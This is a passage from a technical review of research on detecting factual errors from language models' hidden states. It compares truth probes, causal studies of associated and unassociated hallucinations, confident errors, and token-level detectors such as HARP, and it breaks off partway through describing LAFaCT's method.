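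Across all 14 models, the full probe scores from 0.644 to 0.903 and the axis from 0.616 to 0.876. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the full probe's score generally rises with the know-rate, up to 0.883 at 40%. The relation is weaker across families. OLMo-2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have almost the same know-rate, but their probe scores differ by 0.21. Vicidomini warns against such comparisons because the families differ in how they tokenize text and how they tend to continue a prompt.

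He also claims that within each family, the gap between the full probe and the axis narrows as the know-rate rises, but his figures don't consistently support this. The gap grows slightly with the know-rate in the two Granite models, and from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the Gemma family, the instruction-tuned model has the lower know-rate but also the smaller gap, 0.007 against 0.098.

### The overlap on unfamiliar facts

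Vicidomini concludes that the hidden states of true and false sentences overlap when the model hasn't learned the facts. He thinks the model has no direction dedicated to the truth of such sentences, only a weak signal spread over many directions that it also uses for other things.

The evidence for this comes from comparing whole datasets. The familiar pairs and CounterFact differ in how well the model knows them, but also in the number of pairs, the kinds of relation and the wording. CounterFact is treated as unfamiliar when compared with the 45 familiar pairs, but as material the model "often knows" when compared with TruthfulQA. The share of the familiar facts that the model knows is also uncertain, since the separate check that Vicidomini describes was informal and used only a handful of prompts.

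A later part of the work sorts CounterFact by relation and counts a relation as known if the axis separates its true and false sentences with an AUROC above 0.6. OLMo-2-1B meets this criterion for 13 of 33 relations. But the criterion measures how readable the truth is, so it can't provide independent evidence that readability depends on knowledge.

Hidden states that overlap along a few directions can still be separable when all directions are used. On the mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the single axis scores 0.638 and a plot of the three leading directions shows no separate clusters, but a full probe on the same states reaches 0.841. The overlap therefore shows that a single axis is a poor detector for this material. To test whether the overlap occurs because the model doesn't know the facts, one could split the CounterFact pairs by whether the model completed the fact correctly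 and score the same probe on each group.

### Where the signal gets lost inside the model

Each layer adds two vectors to a token's state, one from attention and one from a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. Vicidomini fitted one axis to the vector that attention adds at the full stop and another to the whole state, both at the layer where the truth was most readable. In all 14 models, the attention vector separated true from false sentences better than the whole state did. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the attention vector scored 0.821 and the whole state scored 0.690.

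The whole state also contains everything that earlier layers added at the full stop, which obscures part of the difference along a single axis. A full probe on the same Llama state reached 0.831, so the state still contained the information. This supports the explanation that other variation masks the change, and suggests that training can undo much of the masking, at least when the test sentences resemble the training ones.

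A simple probe near the end of a model can also miss a substitution that is readable halfway through. The truth was most readable between about a third and two thirds of the way through each model. Three layers after that peak, the axis's score had fallen from 0.691 to 0.551 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.793 to 0.712 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, even though Vicidomini refitted the axis at the later layer. When he set the feedforward output to zero in those three layers, the scores rose to 0.744 and 0.815. This improved the score in all nine models he tried, by 0.05 to 0.21.

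### Probes on a longer prompt

Hong and colleagues also trained truth probes on CounterFact, using chat models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted a logistic regression to the final token's hidden state at each layer, and its accuracy often exceeded 90% in the middle and late layers. If the probe's scores are normally distributed, 90% accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965, well above most of the AUROCs in the smaller models.

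The implications of this result for substitutions depend on which token was final. Hong and colleagues describe prompts that give the model a true or false sentence as information, then ask a question, and end with "The answer is:". If the probes were applied to these prompts, the final token is a colon, and a whole question separates it from the substituted word. That would be good evidence that a substitution can affect hidden states several tokens later.

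Hong and colleagues say they follow the method of *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024), which trains a classifier at each layer on the representation of the supplied information. A CounterFact sentence used on its own, without a full stop, would end in the substituted word. The description of the probes doesn't specify whether they read that word or an unchanged token, so their accuracy can't show that the signal reaches an unchanged token.

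Even a probe at the colon might detect that the model is about to give a different answer, rather than that the sentence is false. Supplying false information lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CounterFact from 61% to 3%, so the states at the colon would differ partly because of the upcoming answer.

A further experiment suggests that the token a probe scores as most untruthful isn't always the one that introduced the error. When Hong and colleagues removed input tokens whose own states the probes classified as untruthful, accuracy rose from 3% to 16%. They then traced the untruthful signal in those states back to the input tokens that had contributed most to it. Removing the same number of these tokens instead raised accuracy to 59%.

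### Wrong numbers and statistics that need no training

Yeats and colleagues changed a number instead of a name. They gave Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct questions about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word occurs in a sequence. Each response repeated the question and gave an answer, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." To create an error, they added an integer to the correct answer.

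Their three statistics cover the whole sequence, not only the final token:

- The hidden score places the hidden states of all *m* tokens in a matrix *H*, one per row, and computes (1/*m*) log det(*HHᵀ*). This measures the volume that the states span.
- Matrix entropy uses the same matrix product and measures how evenly its eigenvalues are distributed.
- The attention score is the average logarithm of the weight that each token's attention gives to the token itself.

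For the smallest numerical errors and for the most irrelevant answers, the AUROCs were:

| Statistic | Small errors, multiplication | Small errors, history | Small errors, counting | Small errors, all subjects | Irrelevant answers, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Attention score | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

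Each figure is the best score across all layers, so choosing the best layer may partly explain a score such as 0.55. The hidden score detects small multiplication errors well when it is tested only on multiplication answers, but it performs almost at chance when subjects are mixed, because its typical value differs between subjects.

We can't infer from these results how well a trained probe would do at the full stop, because the statistics include the states of the changed digits and reduce a matrix to one number. A low score may mean only that this number is a poor summary of the states.

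### Do the edited copies contain the right answer?

To correct for the differences between subjects, Yeats and colleagues compared each response with six copies in which they had shifted the answer by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction. They subtracted the copies' average statistic from the response's statistic and divided the result by the copies' standard deviation. A correct answer, unlike a wrong one, should have an unusually low value compared with its neighbours.

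The correction raised the hidden score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 and the attention score's from 0.55 to 0.89. At layer 30, the hidden scores of correct answers in all three subjects moved to the low end of the scale.

One of the copies contains the correct answer if the response is off by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction, but not if it is off by any other amount. For example, if the response to 46 × 53 is 2439, the copies contain 2434, 2437, 2438, 2440, 2441 and 2444, and 2438 is correct.

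Having the correct answer among the copies helps the method, but probably not by much. Suppose, with invented values, that the statistic is 10 for every wrong answer and 9 for the correct one. A correct response is then 1 below the average of its six copies, which are all wrong. A wrong response equals the average of its copies if they are all wrong too. If one of them is correct, the average falls to 9.83 and the wrong response is 0.17 above it. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the gap between correct and wrong responses therefore grows from 1 to 1.17. Most of that gap comes from comparing the correct response with six wrong copies, which happens whatever the size of the error. Reporting the results separately for errors of 3 and 4 would show whether the real statistics follow the same pattern.

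The method is harder to apply to names because a word like "Korean" has no obvious neighbours, as a number does. Someone would have to choose a list of alternatives, and the result could depend on how plausible they are. The method also has to locate the answer within the text first, and Yeats and colleagues suggest using a second language model for this.

### A changed digit that ordinary probes miss

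*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) gives the clearest example of a one-token change that is present in the final state but hard to read from it. The paper studies whether models compute intermediate values in arithmetic problems, and doesn't test truth. The relevant experiment looks at a digit that already appears in the question, which is simpler than a computed value.

Shalev Merin took 77 word problems and made ten versions of each, identical except for the last digit of one number. Each prompt ended with "Answer:", and the probe had to identify the digit from the state at the last token, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, was 12% to 27% accurate across four models. After Shalev Merin subtracted the average state of each problem's ten versions, the same kind of probe averaged 79% to 88% accuracy in three of the models and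 was 92% to 97% accurate in the fourth, on problems not in its training data.

Subtracting the average removes what the ten versions share, such as the story and the other numbers. Subtracting the state of just one other version also helped, giving 65% to 90%. More training data helped the ordinary probe only partly. After training on about 45,000 questions, it reached 31% in one larger model and at best 52% in the other.

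The digit's effect on the final state is small compared with the differences between questions, which are especially large in the directions the digit affects. To see whether the small effect or the large differences matter more, Shalev Merin tried other changes at the same place in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives the variance each change caused as a fraction of the variance between questions in the same directions. The ranges cover several layers.

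| Change | Relative variance | Accuracy, ordinary probe | Accuracy, paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different digit | 0.0009–0.0037 | 12–14% | 75–98% |
| A random word in place of the digit | 0.011–0.205 | 24–74% | 95–100% |
| Random noise added to the digit's embedding | 0.0001–0.0010 | 11–15% | 76–99% |

Questions vary about equally along the directions that the three changes affect. The random word stands out because its effect is larger, and it is also the change that an ordinary probe detects best. The size of the change at the input doesn't explain the larger effect, because the noise moved the embedding as far as the random words did but had no more effect at the last token than the digit. In one larger model, Ouro-2.6B, the random words also affected directions in which questions vary less, so the size of the effect was not the only difference.

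This is strong evidence that a one-token change can be too small for an ordinary probe to distinguish from the variation between texts. The evidence directly concerns the identity of the changed token, but a truth signal could be easier to read if the model adds a similar vector to the state after every false sentence.

The texts also differ in how far the changed word or digit is from the end. Shalev Merin put four worked examples before each word problem, and the varied digit could be many tokens from the end. In Ouro-1.4B, an ordinary probe read the digit perfectly at its own position but did no better than chance three tokens later. In Vicidomini's CounterFact sentences, the full stop comes right after the answer, so the model has to carry information about the answer only one token forward. His scores may therefore be too optimistic for an error in the middle of a long response.

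Probes can also score higher when the test items are similar to one another. When the prompts were all bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe identified the digits of both numbers with 96% to 100% accuracy. Truth probes could likewise score higher on sentences built from a few fixed templates than on varied text.

Shalev Merin also warns against reading too much into a successful probe. Changing a number in an irrelevant sentence left a detectable difference at the last token, as did changing a colour word. A probe for a computed value may therefore be reading copies of the inputs. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of the country in which a given city lies. The country was readable at the last token with at least 92% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Yet replacing the whole state at that token with one from a prompt about another country did not change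 the answer at any layer tested up to layer 20, whereas replacing the state at the city's name did.

### Displacement and detection, pair by pair

None of these studies reports both how far the final state moved and whether a probe caught the error for each pair, and no other published study seems to. The comparison of digits, random words and noise comes closest, but it relates the size of the shift to readability for three types of change, not for individual items.

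Vicidomini provides two indirect clues. In the four models he checked, displacement length correlated only weakly with sentence length (−0.12 to −0.23). The negative sign fits the theory of dilution, but the sentences are short and the substituted word always comes just before the full stop. He also rescaled every displacement to the same length before fitting the axis. The axis barely changed, and AUROC changed by at most 0.016, so pairs with unusually large displacements don't determine the axis. This result doesn't show whether the pairs that the axis gets wrong are the ones with small displacements.

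A researcher could easily collect the data for a direct test by recording, for each pair, the length of the displacement, the probe's scores for both sentences, and whether the model completes the fact correctly. If small displacements cause the misses, then among facts the model completes correctly, missed pairs should have shorter displacements than detected ones. If the model's ignorance is the main cause, the misses should occur mostly among facts it fails to complete correctly, even where the displacement is large. If other variation hides the change, the probe should usually score the false sentence as more suspicious than the true one but still place it on the wrong side of the threshold.

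## Causal experiments on models' own wrong answers

The false sentences in controlled tests come from researchers or datasets. When a model writes a wrong name itself, researchers can look for the cause by blocking or corrupting one part of its computation and measuring how much the output changes. Cheang and colleagues used this method to argue that some wrong answers come from the same recall process as correct ones, which leaves a probe little to distinguish them by.

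### How a model recalls a fact

The usual account of how a model gets from "Barack Obama was born in the city of" to "Honolulu" comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. Their experiments support three steps:

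1. In the early layers, the hidden state at the last token of the name accumulates attributes of Obama, mostly from the feedforward networks. When Geva and colleagues decoded such a state for "Iron Man" into words, the top-ranked ones included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".
2. Information about the relation, here "was born in the city of", reaches the last token. Blocking the last token's attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35% to 45%.
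3. In the middle and upper layers, attention carries information from the subject to the last token and extracts the matching attribute, "Honolulu". Blocking attention to the subject in these layers lowered the probability by up to 60%.

The third step took this form in about 70% of the predictions. The first step also varies between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), the early attention layers in Qwen-based models contribute more to recall at the subject's last token than the feedforward networks do.

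A model that answers "Chicago" instead may have stored little about Obama and be guessing a large American city. But if it extracts the wrong city in the last step because Obama is associated with Chicago, its computation could look like successful recall all the way to the answer.

An earlier study found that successful and failed recall differ in the model's hidden states. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, asked Llama-2-7B-chat for each fact in several wordings and compared the wordings that produced the correct answer with those that didn't. They decoded the last token's state at every layer into words. The correct answer reached the top rank about 78% of the time when the model gave it, and 31% of the time when the model failed. A classifier that used only the layer-by-layer probability of the model's chosen word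 identified wrong answers with 88% accuracy.

That accuracy may overstate how well the method detects substitutions. Only about half of the errors that Jiang and colleagues sorted by hand were wrong entities. The others were irrelevant or noncommittal, such as the reply that Isaac Barrow's field was "not clear from the provided biographical information". Such a reply doesn't start with a name, so its first word probably takes a different path through the layers than a recalled answer does.

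### Associated and unassociated errors

In a study first posted in October 2025 and since revised, Cheang and colleagues separated wrong answers by how much they depend on the subject. They gave 12,293 queries built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. All the queries asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so the example of Obama's birthplace wasn't part of the test.

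For each query, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the two distributions and *M* is their average, it equals

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*), where KL(*P*‖*M*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)).

The divergence is 0 when blocking changes nothing and, with base-2 logarithms, at most 1. For example, if all other tokens count as one alternative and blocking lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.40. A fall from 0.3 to 0.2 gives only 0.01.

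Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. They called wrong answers above the threshold "associated hallucinations", because these depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject, and they called wrong answers below it "unassociated hallucinations".

| Type of answer | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
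| Associated error | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's, but their share is larger for famous people. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, LLaMA made unassociated errors on 94% of queries and associated errors on 1%. Among those with the most views, the figures were 34% and 14%, so about three in ten errors were associated. Someone who mostly asks about well-known people would therefore see more associated errors than the overall counts suggest, though still fewer than unassociated ones.

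### Detecting the two types

Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors for the two types of error, each on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, and tested them on 200 of each. The AUROCs for LLaMA, averaged over five random splits, were:

| Input to the detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden states at the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
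| Attention weights from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

For Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. If the scores are roughly normal, LLaMA's last-token probe separates associated errors from correct answers by 0.7 standard deviations and unassociated errors by 2.1. With a cut-off at 0.5, LLaMA's probe caught 60% of associated errors and passed 68% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, it caught 87% and passed 92.5% of correct answers.

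The hidden states show a similar pattern. At layer 25, the last-token states for pairs of correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, as did those for pairs of associated errors. For pairs of unassociated errors, the average was about 0.5. Cheang and colleagues explain that information about the subject makes the states for different people less similar. When little of that information reaches the last token, the states stay similar because the prompts share the same wording.

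The silhouette coefficient measures the overlap between groups by comparing each hidden state's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that the groups overlap. In LLaMA, the coefficient was 0.40 for correct answers and unassociated errors, and 0.00 for correct answers and associated errors.

These results suggest that a detector of unassociated errors mainly recognises unfamiliar subjects. Page views alone reach 0.87, though they contain no information about the answer. The subject's familiarity would not help within a minimal pair, because both sentences have the same subject. This also explains the apparent conflict with Vicidomini's finding that true and false sentences overlap most when the model doesn't know the fact. He compared two sentences about the same unfamiliar subject. Cheang and colleagues compared errors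 about mostly unfamiliar people with correct answers about mostly familiar ones, so the model's ignorance helped their detectors.

### Training a model to refuse

Researchers can also fine-tune a model to decline questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 queries that had led to errors and to keep its original answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. They did this separately for each type of error and then tested the models on 200 new queries of each type.

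After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new queries of that type. It refused queries that had led to associated errors about as often as those it had originally answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new queries of that type and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that associated errors have no consistent pattern for the model to learn. The 33% result is weaker evidence for this than the detection results, because the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights in a single pass over 2,000 examples. A longer run or more data might have taught the model to use whatever signal lets the probe reach 0.69.

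### How much of the similarity is built in

Associated errors are defined as those that change a lot when attention from the subject is blocked, so it is unsurprising that this attention matters as much for them as for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this but say that two other interventions provide independent checks. They corrupted the hidden states layer by layer, at the subject's tokens in one intervention and at the last token in the other. Both affected associated errors about as strongly as correct answers, and unassociated errors much less.

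Corrupting the subject's states can change the answer only if attention carries the corruption to later tokens. An answer that changes when attention from the subject is blocked should therefore usually change under this corruption too, so the two tests are less independent than they seem. Corrupting the last token is a more independent test, although it too will tend to have a larger measured effect on confident predictions, because their probability can fall further.

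The threshold favours confident errors for the same reason. If the most probable name has a probability of only 0.05, blocking attention can't lower that by much. Errors above the threshold will therefore tend to have high probabilities, like correct answers. This may explain much of why answer probability detects associated errors no better than chance.

Other results don't follow so directly from the labels. The subject's hidden states already differ before any attention reaches the last token. In LLaMA's middle layers, the states for unassociated errors are about 5% shorter than those for correct answers, while those for associated errors are nearly the same length. Page views come from outside the model. The trained probes could also use any feature of the state, including ones unrelated to the subject.

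The selection also makes the comparison useful because it removes two cues that a detector might otherwise use, an unfamiliar subject and an uncertain answer. Without them, detection from LLaMA's last-token states reaches an AUROC of 0.69. A finer test would match each error with correct answers of similar divergence, because the correct group still includes many answers that fall below the threshold.

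### Strengthening an association during training

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided the problem with the labels by controlling the associations. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small GPT-2-style models on texts about half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. A high ρ therefore creates associations like the one between surnames ending in "-kov" and Russian birthplaces.

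As ρ rose, every detection method Wang and colleagues tested got worse, including linear probes on hidden states. The same happened when they further trained an existing language model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on the invented profiles. Refusal training also became less effective, and models with 1 billion parameters fared no better than those with 100 million. Since they changed only the strength of the association, this is good evidence that strong associations can cause detection to fail.

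They also tested larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As a stand-in for ρ, they measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, detection got worse as this overlap increased, and most methods did barely better than chance on the fifth of answers with the most overlap. Names that often appear together may also differ from other names in other ways, so this result is less clear than the one from invented people.

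Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about kernel regression, a simplified form of learning. It shows that a model that generalises well will make confident predictions for new cases wherever a strong correlation holds. A detector that flags only low-confidence answers will miss any of these predictions that are wrong. But in the theorem's setting, following the correlation gives the right answer 99% of the time, so most of these predictions would be correct. The theorem also concerns only the confidence of the output, so it doesn't limit what a probe could find in a hidden state.

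### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time poses a similar problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's most probable answer to a question and drew 15 more at random. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

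Tan and colleagues then compared detectors on the two types across four models and two datasets. The ranges of AUROC were:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe on the answering model | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers, so it can't identify errors that researchers selected for their consistent meaning. The probe doesn't depend on this variation. It loses accuracy on these errors but remains well above chance. Its scores come from training and testing on the same dataset, and they were lower when it was trained on the other dataset.

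The second model read the question and the first model's answer. Models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, a probe on its own states scored 0.825, while a probe on Llama-3.1-70B's states for the same text scored 0.874. The larger model probably stores some facts that the smaller one doesn't, which could account for part of the gap. But even a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the combined score to 0.845, which suggests that a second set of states can help even if the second model doesn't store more facts.

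A model can also be confidently wrong about a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) counted a fact as known if a model gave the correct answer in all six attempts. They then added an introduction to the question and collected the cases in which the answer became wrong. Depending on the model and on how they measured certainty, between 10% and 40% of these errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated certain from uncertain answers. Certainty was a poorer guide to correctness in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. About a fifth of the original Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

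Some of these introductions may invite mistakes. One says that Bob, the weaker of two students, will answer and only needs to pass the test. The follow-up study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), therefore added ordinary requests for accurate answers. With these requests, the models still failed on 4% to 11% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. Many of the failures were the kind of substitution that a truth probe would need to catch. When instructed to be truthful, Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean, and Llama gave Greenland's national animal as the Arctic fox instead of the polar bear.

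Linear probes handled the confident errors in this follow-up better than other methods did. Methods based on certainty performed well on errors in general but much worse on confident errors about known facts, while the probes did only slightly worse on them. Training on a larger share of confident errors improved the probes further. A probe can therefore detect errors even when the model is certain of its answer.

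### Whether the state lacks the truth

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect recall rather than truth. Their probe still finds some information about truth, since the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC on LLaMA's associated errors runs from 0.66 to 0.72. They rightly call this far from reliable enough for practical use, but the hidden states may contain more information about truth than the probe found.

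The overlap between groups does not rule out a small difference that a linear probe could detect. The silhouette coefficient uses the full distance between states, and most of that distance reflects which person the query is about, so a short displacement would barely change the coefficient. A probe might also fail to find the right direction with 1,000 examples of each type and several thousand dimensions.

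The choice of layer may matter too. The last-token probe used the final layer, but in Vicidomini's smaller models, the truth was most readable in layers well before the final one. Tan and colleagues chose the best layer for each probe and read the last token of the answer. Their scores on self-consistent errors were higher, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the questions, models and definitions of the errors differ.

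Another possible reason is that Cheang and colleagues' geometric comparison used states from the last token of the prompt, before the model had processed any of its answer. For "The name of the father of [subject] is", the state at "is" has to predict a name. A separate signal that the name is wrong would help little with that prediction, and the model may compute one only after it has written the name, if at all.

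*HACK* provides some causal evidence that the correct answer can still be available inside the model. Simhi and colleagues calculated the average difference between internal activations for correct and wrong answers, and added a multiple of it to the outputs of 48 attention heads while the model answered. This technique, called steering, supplies no facts about the individual question. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors about facts the models had shown they knew, compared with 5% to 7% of errors about facts they had never answered correctly.

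Steering therefore works better when the model has stored the answer, as one would expect if the knowledge survives the error. But even then, it leaves about four in five errors uncorrected. A successful correction also shows only that changing the activations can bring out the right answer. The original hidden state may have contained no sign that the model's answer was false.

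## Which token to read in a generated answer

A model often keeps writing after it has given a wrong name. If it answers that the capital of Connecticut is New Haven and adds three sentences about the city, a probe on the last token has to detect an effect of the error dozens of tokens later. Probing the hidden states at the name instead usually catches more errors, but it requires finding the name first, and a long answer may contain many names to check.

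### Probing the answer tokens

Orgad and colleagues introduced probes on answer tokens in 2024. They let four Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions at whatever length they liked. They trained a linear probe at each position and chose the best layer on validation data. For the two instruction-tuned models, the AUROCs were:

| Model and task | Last token of the question | Last token of the response | Last answer token |
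|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trivia | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, pronouns | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, maths | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, trivia | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3, pronouns | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3, maths | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The trivia questions most closely resemble factual substitutions. On these questions, moving the probe from the end of the response to the answer raised AUROC by 0.14 for Mistral but only 0.02 for Llama 3. The distance between the answer and the end of the text therefore explains little of why the probe still misses errors in Llama's trivia answers.

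A probe at the end of the question reads the hidden state before the model has generated an answer, yet for Mistral's trivia answers it did better than a probe at the end of the response. Much of what these probes detect must therefore be how likely the model is to get a question wrong. Similarly, Cheang and colleagues found that the number of views a person's page received predicted errors.

Another experiment removes this cue. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one that the answer-token probe scored as most likely to be correct. All 30 answers share the same question, so its difficulty can't affect which one is selected. The selected answers were more accurate than the model's usual answers on all three tasks. The gain reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, including those where the model gave a right and a wrong answer about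 equally often. This is good evidence that the hidden state at a name depends partly on whether the name is correct.

Errors that a model repeats are harder to recognise. Separate probes were used to identify how a model behaves when it answers the same trivia question many times. Their AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

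To find the answer tokens in responses to open-ended questions, Orgad and colleagues first searched each response for the correct answer from the dataset. If it wasn't there, they asked an instruction-tuned Mistral model to extract the short answer, tried up to five times, and dropped the question if every attempt failed. In a separate check on 1,000 trivia questions, the four models extracted the answer from their own responses 95% to 99% of the time.

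A detector in real use doesn't have the correct answer to search for, so a model would have to extract every answer. The mixed procedure could also have inflated the scores. In a correct response, the search marks the exact wording in the dataset, while in a wrong one the Mistral model sets where the name starts and ends. If the model tends to include a title or a middle name, the probe could learn to recognise that difference. Extracting every answer the same way would rule this out.

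When tested on a different kind of task from the one it was trained on, a probe also rarely did better than a simple score based on output probabilities. Token position may matter less for research into how models represent truth than for detection. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) compares the last token of the response, the last answer token and the token just before the answer, and finds the same trends at all three in experiments on 12 models.

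### Where a long name gives itself away

Most names take up several tokens. Orgad and colleagues got better results from the last token of the answer than from its first token or the token just before the answer. The token right after the answer did about as well. That token may be a comma or a full stop, which fits Vicidomini's finding that a full stop directly after a swapped word can carry a readable signal.

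Output probabilities show the opposite pattern. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied responses that four models wrote from source documents. Annotators had marked passages, typically six to eight tokens long, that contradicted the documents or added unsupported information. At each token, Snel and Oh measured the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is high when many continuations are plausible. Entropy separated the first token of a marked passage from unmarked tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the passage, no measure they tried scored much above 0.5.

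Suppose a model wrongly names Ludwig van Beethoven as the composer of a piece. It might give "Ludwig" a probability of 0.3, "van" 0.98 and "Beethoven" 0.99 (invented numbers, with each word as one token). The last two are high because the rest of the name is easy to predict after "Ludwig". The negative logarithms of the three probabilities are 1.20, 0.02 and 0.01. A detector that averages them gets 0.41, and one that uses only "Beethoven" gets 0.01. The longer the name, the less the uncertain first word affects the average.

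A hidden state at the end of the name can still reveal the error, because the model computes that state after reading the whole name. The probabilities for "Ludwig", by contrast, come from the state just before the name. Snel and Oh expected hidden states to show an even stronger advantage for the first token, but didn't test this. The results from Orgad and colleagues suggest the opposite, at least for answers to short questions.

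The figure of 0.8 may also be too optimistic for substitutions. The first token of a name is often hard to predict even when the name is correct. Snel and Oh compared the first tokens of marked passages with unmarked tokens in general, so entropy could have scored well partly by detecting where names and other phrases begin. A fairer baseline would be the first tokens of correct names. A wrong name can also start the same way as the right one. If a model writes "University of Cambridge" instead of "University of Oxford", the error begins at "Cambridge".

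### Combining scores from many tokens

Without a way to locate the answer, a detector can score every token and combine the results. The cost is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that the score at the one wrong token is 2 standard deviations higher on average than at a correct token, and that scores at different tokens vary independently and normally. For responses of 10 and 50 tokens, the AUROCs are:

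| Score for the whole response | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the wrong token, with its position known | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Highest score | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Average score | 0.67 | 0.58 |

In this example, the highest score is more reliable than the average, because the other tokens affect it only if one of them scores higher. But both become less reliable as the response gets longer. A trained detector can reduce this problem by learning to give low scores to words such as "the" and "of", which are rarely the error.

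*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) scores every token in the response and uses the highest score. Its detector uses the matrix that converts a final-layer hidden state into next-token scores to find the roughly 5% of directions in the state that affect those scores least. A small neural network then rates each token from these directions alone. For the response "The capital of the United States is Shanghai!", the detector gave "Shanghai" a score of 0.73. In the same sentence with "Washington", every token scored below 0.01.

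Hu and colleagues call these directions the reasoning subspace, though their method selects them only for having little direct effect on the next token. On TriviaQA, their detector, HARP, reached an AUROC of 0.928 for Qwen2.5-7B. The best competing method, HaloScope, reads the last token and reached 0.853. However, HARP trains on labelled answers and HaloScope on unlabelled ones, and labels alone can make a difference of this size. In separate experiments on Llama 2, HaloScope averaged 0.737 with partial supervision and 0.829 with full supervision.

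Hu and colleagues also ran their detector without selecting directions, and its AUROC fell from 0.84–0.89 to 0.63–0.74. The selection therefore matters, but no experiment compares the highest score with a last-token reading of the same features. The test data may also have made the task easier, since they included all the questions for which none of the model's ten sampled answers was right. A detector that recognises unfamiliar questions would do well on those.

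The Llama 2 figures for HaloScope come from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAFaCT*, who let a detector find the important tokens before judging them. It works in four steps:

1. A small classifier reads the last token's state at the middle layer and estimates whether the response is factual.
2. An attribution method, DeepLIFT, traces this estimate back to the words. It compares the network's activations with those for a sequence of meaningless padding tokens, and calculates how much each token contributed to the difference.
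3. The detector keeps the tokens of the response with the largest contributions.
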